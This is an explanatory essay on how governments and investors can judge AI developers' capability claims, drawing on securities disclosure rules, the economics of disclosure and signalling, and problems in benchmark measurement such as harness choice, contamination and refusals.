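# Trust in AI Companies' Capability Claims: Governments, Public Markets and Investor Disclosure

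## What a capability claim is and who relies on it

A capability claim is a developer's statement about what an AI system can do now or will be able to do. The claims that matter most come from frontier developers, the few companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. They include OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and Google DeepMind. Many of their claims are modest, such as that a new model writes cleaner code than the last one. Others, called transformative-capability claims, describe abilities that, if real, would change whole industries, national security or the pace of AI research.

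Investors value companies partly on their capability claims, and governments base policy on them, often before anyone outside the developer has run a test. In 2026, the investors exposed to these claims expanded from a few dozen funds to anyone with a brokerage account. SpaceX, which owns Elon Musk's AI company xAI, sold shares to the public in June. Anthropic followed in November with a sale that raised $81.3 billion, the largest on record according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*.

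### Five kinds of claim

The most familiar kind of capability claim reports a measured result. Anthropic wrote in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) that, before their release, its new models had formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. Formalising a proof means rewriting it so that a computer can check every step. Anyone who has the file can repeat that check, so the formalisation itself is very hard to fake. The 30-hour figure is harder to verify because it depends on Anthropic's own timing and its account of how much help people gave.

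A developer may also describe a model that it has not released to the public. When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos in April 2026, only people the company had given access could try the model. Everyone else had only Anthropic's description and whatever evidence came with it.

Forecasts concern systems that do not exist yet, so nobody can test them when they are made. In March 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said at the Council on Foreign Relations that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. He did give a timeframe and a number, but he left open whose code counted and how to measure AI's share of it. Such loose terms give a forecaster room to argue later about whether the forecast came true.

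Warnings of danger contain capability claims, even though they look like the opposite of boasting. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that in September 2026 Amodei urged AI companies to slow down, arguing that their models were doing more and more of the work of creating their successors. That danger is real only if the models are good at AI research, which may give a regulator a reason to intervene and an investor a reason to buy.

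Developers also make claims about cost and efficiency, which get less attention than they deserve given how much of a developer's business depends on them. Anthropic wrote that Fable 5.2 produces output up to 30% faster than its predecessor and costs less. The price is $8 per million tokens (words or pieces of words) that the customer sends and $40 per million that the model writes. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* measured the cost of finishing a task, which is closer to what a customer pays for. On its "max" setting, the model ranked first of 74 for intelligence but was the most expensive of 73, at $26.54 a task. It was also the second slowest, at about 44 minutes a task, partly because it wrote 275 million tokens over the whole test, against a median of 72.8 million. These results don't contradict Anthropic's claims, because a model can be cheaper per token than its predecessor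 and still be the most expensive way to get a job done. But a buyer who read only the announcement would not have learned how much the model costs per task.

### Who acts on them, and what a mistake costs

People who rely on capability claims can go wrong by believing a false one or ignoring a true one. The harm from each mistake depends on who makes it.

Private investors buy shares from a developer before it lists on a stock exchange. If they believe a false claim, they can lose what they paid, and they may have trouble selling because their shares have no public market. They can also miss gains by being too sceptical. Anthropic was valued at $380 billion in February 2026 (O'Brien, 2026, *Anthropic's $380 billion valuation vaults it next to OpenAI, SpaceX*). In late May it raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion (Bloomberg Law, 2026, *Anthropic Files Confidentially for IPO in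 Race With OpenAI*). An investor who stayed out in February because they doubted the company's claims missed most of that rise, only a small part of which came from the $65 billion of new money. The rise shows that later buyers believed the claims or believed in the revenue, but it does not prove that the claims were true.

Buyers of listed shares face the same two losses, but they can sell in seconds and most of them know far less. Anthropic set aside up to 20% of its offering for individual investors, according to *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO* (Revell, 2026). Others will become owners without choosing to, because index funds buy whatever shares their index contains. *Anthropic makes stock market debut* (Revell, 2026) noted that such funds could soon put Anthropic into 401(k) plans, the retirement accounts many Americans have through their employers.

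Some people have money at stake in a developer's claims without owning any part of the developer. For example, an investor may own shares in a publisher of legal databases when an AI company announces a model that does legal research. She risks selling shares in a sound business for too little if the claim is false, or keeping shares in a business that is losing its revenue if the claim is true. The reports she receives come from the publisher, whose managers may know no more about the new model than she does.

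Regulators can take a useful product off the market if they believe an unfounded warning, or leave the public exposed if they dismiss a sound one or trust a false assurance that a model's safeguards work. Three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, the US government forced the company to make it unavailable after learning of a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, thought this was an overreaction because determined experts can jailbreak any model. If so, users lost a good tool for no benefit, but if the jailbreak gave access to something dangerous, each extra day online was a risk.

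Defence ministries and procurement agencies are customers, so a false claim can waste their money, and the system may then fail when people depend on it in the field. If they ignore a true claim, their country may end up with worse tools than its adversary, or with networks open to a kind of attack it had been warned about.

Legislators are the slowest to act and to correct their mistakes. A statute written around an ability that never arrives can burden companies for years before anyone repeals it, and a legislature that ignores a true claim has no law ready when the ability arrives. Even legislators who believe the right claims have to write legal definitions. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that anyone who wants to regulate frontier developers still needs a definition of AI-driven self-improvement.

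### What the developer knows and outsiders do not

The developer holds the model, the logs of its test runs, and the unfavourable results. Outsiders see what the developer chooses to publish and what they can learn by using the released product.

Sometimes the effect is trivial. A system card is the technical document in which a developer reports its tests of a new model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 came out on 9 June, and the company corrected it two days later. Among other things, it had named the wrong effort setting as the one at which Fable 5 did best on a test called Vending-Bench. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing the correction, but people with access to the test logs are best placed to notice such a mistake.

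A more serious case is Anthropic's claim about how much AI is speeding up its own research. This is a transformative-capability claim because a developer whose models help build better models could outpace its competitors and overseers. Anthropic addresses the subject in periodic risk reports. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, reviewed the February 2026 report and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion (METR, 2026). Anthropic had relied on a survey of how its staff used the models, which METR considered weak evidence about the overall level of risk because of its sample size, framing and coarse questions.

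In the public version of the August edition, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research significantly, though "not yet by a factor of 2". Anthropic was less certain in a private version that METR had access to. According to Brinsa, the company's central estimate there was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated from numbers in the private version that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. The public statement was therefore defensible, but readers had no way to know how close the judgment had been. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but also considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's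 own early-warning threshold.

METR then got more inside access than outsiders usually do. Over 11 weeks between August and October 2026, a small team examined internal performance data on released and unreleased models, computing and staffing figures, and staff surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. According to Lorica's summary, METR found that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace, and that growth in computing power did not explain the change. METR tentatively estimated that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. The factor of two is uncertain, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and it drops to 1.4 when the calculation includes models from other developers.

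The public cannot do much to narrow that range. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it did so because the material could help other developers move faster. That concern is reasonable, but it would apply to nearly any good evidence on this subject. The agreement did let METR disclose that redactions had taken place and whether its findings depended on them.

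Findings also lose their qualifications as others repeat them. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) opened by reporting that Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year before. That summary omitted both the range and the restriction to well-defined tasks.

The gap is not always this wide. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot study of the risks from AI agents working inside the companies. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* could state that, apart from exceptions noted in the text, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions.

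### What private and listed companies must publish

US law narrows the gap for some companies but not for others. The Securities and Exchange Commission's guide *Exchange Act Reporting and Registration* (2024) sets out the duties of a company with listed shares. The company must file an annual report on Form 10-K and quarterly reports on Form 10-Q, and its chief executive and chief financial officer must personally certify the financial information and some of the other information in these reports. It must also report certain events on Form 8-K, often within four business days. All of these reports go into a public database immediately. Anthropic became subject to these rules when its registration statement took effect on 18 November 2026.

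These duties were not designed with AI models in mind. The guide's examples of events that call for a Form 8-K include a major contract, an acquisition, a change of auditor and the departure of a director. They do not include a model failing a safety test or doing much worse than the company had said it would. The company may still have to disclose such a result if it is material, meaning likely to matter to a reasonable investor's decision, but the company is the first to judge whether it is.

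The reports may also become less frequent. In May 2026 the SEC proposed letting companies report every six months instead of every three, according to Newsfile's *SEC Proposes Amendments to Permit Optional Semiannual Reporting by Public Companies* (2026). It was still a proposal in late November, when Knowledge at Wharton's *How Would Semi-Annual Reporting Affect Firms, Investors, and Capital Formation?* (2026) presented a group of professors' view that the SEC had overstated the benefits and understated the harms. An AI company can release several versions of a model between six-monthly reports, as Anthropic did when it went from Fable 5 to Fable 5.2, with a version in between, in five months.

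A private company has none of these periodic duties. It can keep its accounts, contracts and test results to itself, apart from what it tells its investors and what other laws require, although lying to those investors is still fraud. Even a very large developer can avoid these duties if it has few enough shareholders. According to the SEC, a company that has neither listed nor made a registered public offering must register only if it has more than $10 million in assets and either 2,000 shareholders or 500 who are not accredited investors (roughly, wealthy or professional investors). The company doesn't have to count employees who received their shares as pay.

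OpenAI, for example, announced in June 2026 that it had confidentially submitted a draft registration statement, which let the SEC's staff read it while the public could not. The company, then valued at $852 billion, added that some of the things it wanted to do were "likely easier as a private company", as CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO* reported. In September its chief executive, Sam Altman, ruled out a listing that year, according to Chen (2026) in *Sam Altman says OpenAI won't file for IPO this year*. Two companies that compete for the same customers and make the same sorts of claims about their models therefore ended 2026 with very different disclosure duties.

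### Three public bodies

The SEC reviews what companies tell investors and punishes false statements. It does not test AI models.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, tests AI models before and after release. It works under agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*.

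The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the British government's counterpart, also tests frontier models and studies the risks they pose. It is a research body and cannot fine a developer or order a model off the market.

CAISI and UK AISI can find out that a developer has overstated what its model does, but compensating shareholders who relied on the statement is not their job. The SEC can pursue the company for misleading investors, but it needs evidence about the model from someone else. Different bodies are therefore equipped to determine whether a capability claim is true and who is responsible if it is false.

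## When a developer's own statement is worth believing

Outsiders often have to judge a capability claim before CAISI, UK AISI or anyone else has tested the model. They have only the statement and what they know about the developer's reasons for making it. Economists have studied this problem since the 1970s, mostly using the examples of used cars, job applicants and boxes of fruit, and much of what they found applies to AI developers. A seller's statement can be worth believing, but that depends heavily on whether anyone can check it later and what the seller would lose by lying.

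### What silence reveals

The easiest claims to trust are those that anyone can check afterwards, such as a score on a public test. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, asked how much a seller would disclose about such a fact if the law forbade lying but allowed silence. In his example, a seller has boxes that can hold up to 100 apples. If he labels a box as holding at least six, a sensible buyer concludes that it holds exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said so and charged more. By the same reasoning, the buyer assumes that an unlabelled box is empty. The seller can foresee this, so he does best to print the true number. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proved much the same result for a salesman who can withhold data but not misreport them, and called the buyer's attitude "extreme skepticism".

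Economists call this process unravelling. Suppose five developers have run the same test and scored 100, 80, 60, 40 and 20. Outsiders know the five scores but not which developer got which, so they value each silent developer at the average score of all the silent ones. While all five are silent, that average is 60, so the developers with 100 and 80 gain by publishing. The average of the remaining three is 40, so the developer with 60 publishes. The average then falls to 30, and the developer with 40 publishes too. Outsiders can now tell that the last developer scored 20, even if it stays silent.

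If real markets worked like this, a law forcing developers to publish their results would add nothing to a law against lying. The argument holds even if outsiders have never dealt with the developer before, but only if they notice its silence and ask who would gain from it. Many readers of a launch announcement do neither, so a weak developer can hide its weakness from them by staying silent.

Announcements are also selective, as in Milgrom's model of a salesman who has many pieces of data about a product and a buyer who can absorb only a few. In one equilibrium (where neither side can do better by changing its behaviour alone), the salesman reports the most favourable few and the buyer assumes that everything else is no better than the worst item reported. A reader could treat a table of ten benchmark scores in the same way, at least if the scores are comparable. The number of tests the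 developer ran also matters, because the ten best results out of 12 are much stronger evidence than the ten best out of 200. Milgrom's basic model assumes that the buyer can verify the statement "I have reported everything I know", but outsiders can hardly ever do this with a frontier developer.

### Why weak developers can stay silent

Unravelling stops early if developers lose something by disclosing. Suppose each of the five developers loses 15 points by publishing. The developers with 100 and 80 still publish because they keep 85 and 65, compared with 60 if they stay silent. The developer with 60 then publishes too, because it keeps 45 rather than the 40 it would get by staying silent. But the developer with 40 would keep only 25, and outsiders value the last two at 30, so both stay silent. The better of the two loses 10 points because outsiders group it with the worse one, but it would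 lose 15 by publishing.

Verrecchia worked out the general result in 1983. As Richarson (2001) summarises it in *Discretionary Disclosure*, the higher the cost of disclosure, the better a firm's news has to be before it publishes. If the cost in the example rose to 25, the developer with 60 would also stay silent. In a later model of Verrecchia's, firms disclose more readily when their information is precise, because withholding it then does them more harm. A developer should therefore find it harder to withhold the result of a rigorous, well-known test than a vague internal impression.

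Economists commonly interpret the cost of disclosure as the help it gives rivals. Anthropic gave that reason when it redacted most of METR's best evidence about the pace of Anthropic's research. An outsider's suspicion should depend on what the developer withholds. A detailed account of how a model reached a score could show competitors which methods work, so a developer can have innocent reasons to keep it secret. Competitors would learn much less from the score alone, so a developer has a weaker excuse for withholding it.

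Managers also stay silent when rivals would learn nothing useful. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, argues that they can hold back information that would move the share price without changing the firm's future earnings, such as an earnings forecast, because outsiders can't be sure they have it. If the original five developers are joined by five that never ran the test but would have got the same spread of scores, and publishing is free again, the developers with 100, 80 and 60 publish. The two with 40 and 20 stay silent, as do the five without a result. The true average of those seven is about 51, and outsiders value each of them at that average, so silence gains the developer with 40 about 11 points and the one with 20 about 31. The five without a result each lose about 9 points, because outsiders would otherwise have valued them at 60.

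*Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* describes a close variant in which the test sometimes comes back inconclusive. The seller announces a good result and keeps quiet about a bad one, and the buyer can't distinguish that silence from an inconclusive test. AI developers can often excuse their silence this way, because many new abilities have no agreed test and "we haven't measured it" is a plausible answer. By Dye's reasoning, a rule requiring every developer to run a particular test by a particular date would help even if nobody had to publish the result, because outsiders would know the result existed and could draw their own conclusions from silence.

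### Claims that nobody can check

If any of the statements discussed so far were false, a buyer could eventually find out. Grossman contrasts the weight of a diamond, which is easy to check, with a doctor's boast of being "the best ulcer doctor in the world", which is hard to check because it doesn't specify what "best" means. Forecasts with undefined terms are hard to check for the same reason, and outsiders can't check even a specific description of an unreleased model.

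*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* sorts most of the theory into two traditions. In one, started by Grossman and Milgrom, speakers can withhold information but can't lie. In the other, known as cheap talk, they can say anything without penalty. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) helped found the second tradition by showing that cheap talk can still convey coarse information, in effect revealing which of several ranges the truth lies in. The talk becomes more informative as the interests of speaker and listener converge.

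For example, suppose that a model's true score is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. Outsiders want an accurate estimate, while the developer wants them to believe a figure 10 points above the truth. Exact reports won't work, because the developer would add 10 points, outsiders would learn to subtract them, and the developer would then add more. But the developer can credibly use two vague messages, "weak" for scores below 30 and "strong" for scores above it. Outsiders take these to mean about 15 and about 65, the midpoints of the two ranges. A developer whose score is exactly 30 wants them to believe 40, which is equally far from both estimates, so it has no preference between the messages. Developers below 30 do better with "weak" and those above 30 do better with "strong", so nobody gains by lying. If the developer wanted to exaggerate by only 2 points, as many as five ranges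 could work. If it wanted to exaggerate by 25 points or more, outsiders could learn nothing from its messages.

A developer that is raising money is often harder to believe, because it may want investors to accept the highest figure they will believe, whatever the truth is. If it could make false claims without consequences, investors would have no reason to listen. But false claims can lead to lawsuits and penalties. They can also damage a frontier developer's reputation, which matters because it announces new models every few months to much the same customers and journalists. Reputation discourages false claims most effectively when the claims are small and people can check them quickly. It is a weaker safeguard when a claim could help raise tens of billions of dollars in a single share sale.

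### Signals that cost more when the claim is false

A developer that can't prove its claim can still do something that would be foolish if the claim were false. Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, worked out when such behaviour is informative, using employers who can't tell good workers from bad ones before hiring. In his example, some workers produce 1 and others produce 2, and education makes neither group more productive. Each unit of education costs the less productive workers 1 and the more productive workers 0.5, in money and effort. Employers pay 2 to anyone with at least y* units of education and 1 to everyone else.

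The less productive workers skip education if 2 − y* is less than 1, so y* must be above 1. The more productive workers get the education if 2 − y*/2 is greater than 1, so y* must be below 2. Any requirement between 1 and 2 therefore separates the two groups, even though the education is useless to the employer. If education cost both groups the same, no requirement would separate them, because any level that attracted one group would attract the other too.

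An expensive gesture proves little about a model if a developer with a worse one could make it for the same price. A lavish launch, for example, costs the same whatever the model can do. Spending billions of dollars on data centres is somewhat better evidence, but mainly of what the managers believe, and even that is doubtful if most of the money belongs to someone else. Giving independent testers unrestricted access to the model is a much better signal, because a developer has far more to lose from it if its claim is false.

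Charging customers only for tasks that the model completes is another good signal. It resembles the warranties Grossman considered for qualities that are too costly to describe or inspect. A lawyer who charges $10,000 for a win and $1,000 for a loss doesn't need to explain her past cases to the client. In Grossman's model, buyers who dislike risk conclude that a seller who offers less than a full warranty is hiding poor quality. The warranty has to depend on an event that both sides can observe. "The model resolved the customer's complaint" might qualify, but "the model sped up our research" probably wouldn't. Grossman's main case also assumes that the buyer can't affect the outcome, but an AI system's success depends heavily on how people use it, so even an honest developer has a reason to refuse a full warranty.

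### Talk that two audiences hear at once

Public statements reach audiences with different interests. Farrell and Gibbons (1989), in *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences*, showed that this can make a statement more or less credible than it would be in private. Their model has two possible states of the world. In each state, let v be what the speaker gains with one audience by telling the truth instead of lying, and w the gain with the other. Honest talk with the first audience in private is possible only if v is at least zero in both states. In public, v + w must be at least zero in both states, so a strong incentive to be honest with one audience can outweigh a weak incentive to deceive the other.

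Farrell and Gibbons give the example of a firm that talks about its finances to bond raters and to a trade union. The firm always wants the raters to think it is rich and the union to think it is poor, so neither should believe what it says in private. When both are listening, a lie that helps the firm with one audience hurts it with the other, so it may do best by telling the truth. They call this effect mutual discipline.

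A second audience can also prevent honest communication, an effect called subversion. Someone who writes a letter of recommendation may be less frank if the subject is going to read it. An AI developer might likewise be candid with a government testing body in private but far less so when investors and competitors can hear. The version of Anthropic's August risk report that METR could read expressed less certainty than the public version. Subversion could explain the difference, but so could an ordinary wish to keep numbers from competitors.

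The theory has some experimental support. In a laboratory study, *Cheap Talk with Multiple Audiences*, Battaglini and Makarov found that people conveyed more information in games where the theory allows honest talk than in games where it predicts only meaningless messages. They also found clear evidence that adding a second audience changed what the speaker communicated to the first. But their subjects played a simple game with known pay-offs, and people outside a developer know its pay-offs much less well.

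### Is a warning of danger marketing?

A developer that warns of danger usually wants to attract investors without inviting regulation, which makes its warning a natural case for mutual discipline.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a warning is worth 10 to a developer whose model has the dangerous ability, because investors will pay more for its shares. It is worth only 4 to a developer whose model lacks the ability, because later tests will reveal this and erase part of the gain. Both expect the same cost from the regulation that a warning brings.

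| Expected cost of regulation | Net gain from warning if the ability is real | Net gain from warning if it is not | What a listener can conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 2 | Nothing, because both developers warn |
| 7 | 3 | −3 | A developer that warns has the ability |
| 12 | −2 | −8 | Nothing, because neither developer warns |

The warning is informative only when the expected cost of regulation lies between 4 and 10. Below that range, a developer can afford to warn even if it has no real danger to report, and above it, even a developer with a real danger keeps quiet. Without the prospect of later tests, a false warning would be as profitable as a true one, and no level of regulation would separate the two developers. This is nearly the case when owners can sell their shares before the tests.

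People who regard danger warnings as marketing think the real situation resembles the top row. Talk of danger makes the product sound powerful and can draw attention away from more ordinary faults, such as high costs or unreliable work. Legislators are slow, so the regulation may never come. If it does, a large developer may be able to afford compliance more easily than its smaller rivals and might even welcome the rules, in which case the second audience would impose no discipline.

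The opposing argument is that developers lose revenue or freedom when they issue warnings. A company that holds back a model loses the sales it would have made, and frightened customers may go elsewhere. If harm follows, lawyers can use the warning to show that the company knew of the risk. Governments can also act quickly when they want to. The order to withdraw Claude Fable 5 followed a jailbreak rather than a warning from the company, but it showed developers how much they could lose if a government became worried.

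The announcement of Claude Mythos in April 2026 revived this argument. A developer's actions are more informative than its sincerity, though people on both sides tend to treat the argument as a question about sincerity. A sincere developer can be wrong about its model, and a true warning can also be excellent advertising. A developer that held back a finished model gave up revenue if customers wanted to buy the model and the developer had the computing power to run it. If it lacked the computing power, holding the model back may have cost it nothing.

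It also matters whether the developer let outsiders run tests that could have proved it wrong, and whether it did so before selling shares. A developer that believes its own warning should repeat it in its prospectus and to its customers, support rules that would bind its own current models, and withdraw the warning if good tests find nothing. A warning meant as marketing would be loudest around fundraising, its evidence would stay private, and the proposed rules would fall mostly on other companies or on models that don't exist yet. Amodei's September 2026 call for a slowdown is hard to classify by timing alone. It came two months before Anthropic sold shares to the public, when talk of powerful models could help the share price, but a slowdown would have held back the company those investors were about to buy into.

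### How far a claim should move an outsider

An outsider who can't determine a developer's motives can still estimate how much more often developers make a claim when it is true than when it is false. The outsider can then use Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability given new evidence, to calculate how much the developer's statement should change the probability that the claim is true.

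In a hypothetical group of 1,000 developers, 200 have a particular capability. Before hearing any claims, an outsider should give each developer a 20% chance of having it. Of the 200 developers with the capability, 180 (90%) claim to have it. So do 240 (30%) of the 800 without it, some because they are lying and others because they have misjudged their own models. Of the 420 claims, 180 are true. A claim is therefore useful evidence, because it raises the probability from 20% to about 43%, but it is still more likely to be false than true.

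Silence is informative too. Of the 580 developers that say nothing, only 20 have the capability, so a silent developer has about a 3% chance of having it.

Now an independent evaluator tests the 420 developers that made the claim. The test detects the capability in 80% of the models that have it (its sensitivity) and wrongly reports it in 5% of those that don't (its false-positive rate). Of the 180 developers whose claim is true, 144 pass, as do 12 of the 240 whose claim is false. A developer that passes therefore has a 144/156, or 92%, probability of having the capability. For one that fails, the probability is 36/264, or about 14%, which is lower than before it made the claim.

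The test changes the outsider's estimate much more than the claim does because it better distinguishes developers that have the capability from those that don't. A developer with the capability is three times as likely as one without it to make the claim, but 16 times as likely to pass the test. A pass alone would have raised the estimate from 20% to 80%.

These figures depend on the test working equally well on every developer, but developers that want to make a false claim have a reason to prepare for it. If they trained their models on the test's questions and the false-positive rate among them rose to 30%, 72 of the false claimants would pass instead of 12. An outsider who saw a developer pass could then be only 67% sure that its claim was true.

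## How a capability claim is measured and checked

Outsiders usually learn more from a test than from a developer's statement, but a published score depends on choices that the score doesn't show. Someone picks the tasks, builds the software that connects the model to them, sets the number of attempts, marks the answers and decides which results to publish. GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November 2026, scored 100% on a reasoning test called ARC-AGI-3 with one setup and 70.3% with another.

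### Choosing the tasks

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks that stands in for a wider ability. ARC-AGI-3 measures how efficiently a system learns something new by putting it into turn-based puzzle games without explaining the rules or the goal. People can solve all of the games, according to *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* by ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test. ARC Prize publishes some games and holds others back. Scores depend on which games are used, even with the same software. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model from July 2026, scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% in ARC Prize's official results.

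SWE-bench Verified, for a long time the usual test of programming ability, shows how a good set of tasks can become unreliable. In each task, a model must fix a problem in a real piece of open-source software, and automated tests check the fix. OpenAI published the benchmark in August 2024 as a cleaned-up version of an older one, which included some impossible tasks. Developers across the industry then quoted scores on it when they launched new models.

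OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified 18 months later. *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (2026) cites contamination, meaning that models had been trained on some of the problems, so a high score could reflect memory as well as skill. Many of the automated tests were also faulty. Some rejected correct fixes that differed from the one their author had in mind, and others checked for things the task had never mentioned. These faults make the effect of contamination worse, because a model trained on the original fix may meet an unstated requirement that a programmer couldn't guess.

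OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as the replacement for SWE-bench Verified. Less than five months later, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (2026) estimated that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks were broken too. If all of those tasks rejected correct work, a perfect programmer who had never seen them would score about 70%, and a model's score of 85% would raise the suspicion that it had seen them before. OpenAI competes on these benchmarks and so has an interest in which ones stay in use, although in criticising SWE-bench Verified it was criticising its own work.

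Companies also use coding scores to decide which tools to buy. In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, Ganhotra (2026) argues that every published leaderboard should come with an audit trail that includes the results of any audits, the hidden requirements in the tests, checks for leaked tasks, and a second score on a cleaned-up subset. The second score would probably help outsiders most, because a model that had memorised leaked tasks should score noticeably lower without them.

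### The software around the model

A harness is the software between a model and its tasks. It determines what information the model receives, which tools it can use and what it retains between steps. When OpenAI investigated GPT-5.6 Sol's poor result on ARC-AGI-3, it found that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. The model could see its past moves and brief notes but not the reasoning behind them, so it had to work out the game again on each move.

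OpenAI then kept the reasoning and summarized text instead of deleting it, as it does in its own products. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, while the model wrote about a sixth as much text. ARC Prize answered that its official scores leave out provider-specific settings to keep comparisons fair, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. OpenAI had good reason to say that the official figure understated what its customers would get, but its own figure could not be used to rank GPT-5.6 Sol against a rival that ran on the official harness.

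By September ARC Prize was publishing results from both kinds of harness. It ran GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of GPT-6.2 Astra, at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model thinks before it acts. These are the scores on the held-back games, with the cost of each run to the nearest thousand dollars:

| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, harness adapted to OpenAI's models | Cost, standard harness | Cost, adapted harness |
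|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

An accurate report could therefore have given GPT-6 Astra any of 12 scores between 17.5% and 99.9%. ARC Prize published them all, while OpenAI's launch text, *GPT-6 Astra*, gave the 99.9% in its opening. Many people compared that figure with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, but the two scores came from different harnesses, as The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* pointed out. On the standard harness, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7% in two months, which is still an enormous improvement.

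The results for GPT-6.2 Astra followed the same pattern. It scored 100% with the adapted harness and 70.3% with the standard one, according to an ARC Prize statement quoted in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026). It gained almost eight points over GPT-6 Astra on the standard harness, but it could hardly improve on the adapted one because GPT-6 Astra had already scored so close to the maximum.

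The choice of harness can also change which company is ahead. ARC Prize's leaderboard lists GPT-6.2 at 100% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%, the latter presumably on a harness adapted to Anthropic's models. On the standard harness, Fable 5.2 scored 79%, almost nine points ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra, according to Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*. The adapted results are more useful for choosing a model for daily work, since customers also get the adapted harness's features. The standard results are better for comparing what the models can do with the same minimal help.

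ARC Prize also tested GPT-6 Astra in a third harness, PRO-LONG, which let the model write and run its own code. In one maze game, the model began with a program for finding its way, then added others for combat and for predicting patrols' movements. The people in ARC Prize's trials had no such tools, so the foundation treats these results as the joint performance of the model and its software.

A claim of improvement compares two scores, and the starting score needs as much scrutiny as the final one. Novaknown's *GPT-6 Astra's 6x Math Gain on Qwen Was a Fix* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra raised the score of a small open model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, on 500 maths problems from 7.9% to 48.1% by editing 0.016% of the model's internal numbers. But before the edit, the model in its "thinking" mode had repeated itself until it ran out of space on 93% of the problems. With that mode off, which is the default,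 the unedited model scored between 44% and 52%. Astra had repaired a real fault, but users could have got much the same benefit by keeping the default setting. The same kind of edit to a Google model that rarely got stuck raised its score from 6.8% to at most 7.7%.

### Attempts and marking

If attempts are independent, a model that solves a task on 30% of attempts has a 97% chance (1 − 0.7¹⁰) of solving it at least once in ten attempts, but only about a six-in-a-million chance (0.3¹⁰) of solving it all ten times. A developer could truthfully say that this model can do the task, even though it would be useless to some customers. One success in ten attempts may be enough for a mathematician who can use a proof checker to discard the failures, but not for a bank that needs its payments to go through.

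Repeating a whole benchmark creates a similar problem. If a model's score varies by chance from run to run, with a standard deviation of two points, the best of ten runs will be about three points above the average. Three points is often enough to take first place, so a reader needs to know whether a score is an average or the best result.

The meaning of a 100% score depends on how the test is marked. ARC-AGI-3 compares the number of moves a model makes with the number people need, so a model that solves every game but takes too many moves doesn't earn full marks. OpenAI estimated that the average human tester would score 48%. With the adapted harness at maximum effort, GPT-6 Astra used fewer moves than the median person on 96% of levels.

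Refusals cause more trouble for testers. Claude Fable 5 had filters that screened each question for topics such as biology and cybersecurity. In Anthropic's apps, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered the flagged questions. Customers who connected their own software to Fable 5 got a refusal unless they chose to send the question on to Opus 4.8. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, in the newsletter The Batch, described how this affected testers.

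Vals AI, an evaluation company, found that Fable 5 scored 93.18% on graduate-level science questions and ranked second when Opus 4.8 answered the questions it refused. When refusals counted as wrong answers, Fable 5 scored 55.56% and ranked 94th. On Vals AI's overall index, counting refusals as wrong lowered the score only from 75.14% to 74.92%. A customer who needed help with biology would have learned very little from the overall score.

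Artificial Analysis combined the two models' answers into a single score, with Opus 4.8 handling about 8% of the tasks. ARC Prize declined to run its verified tests because Anthropic required all users to let it keep their questions for 30 days, and the foundation didn't want to hand over its hidden games. A test without the filters would not have answered the question either, because the public couldn't buy that version.

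### Choosing what to publish

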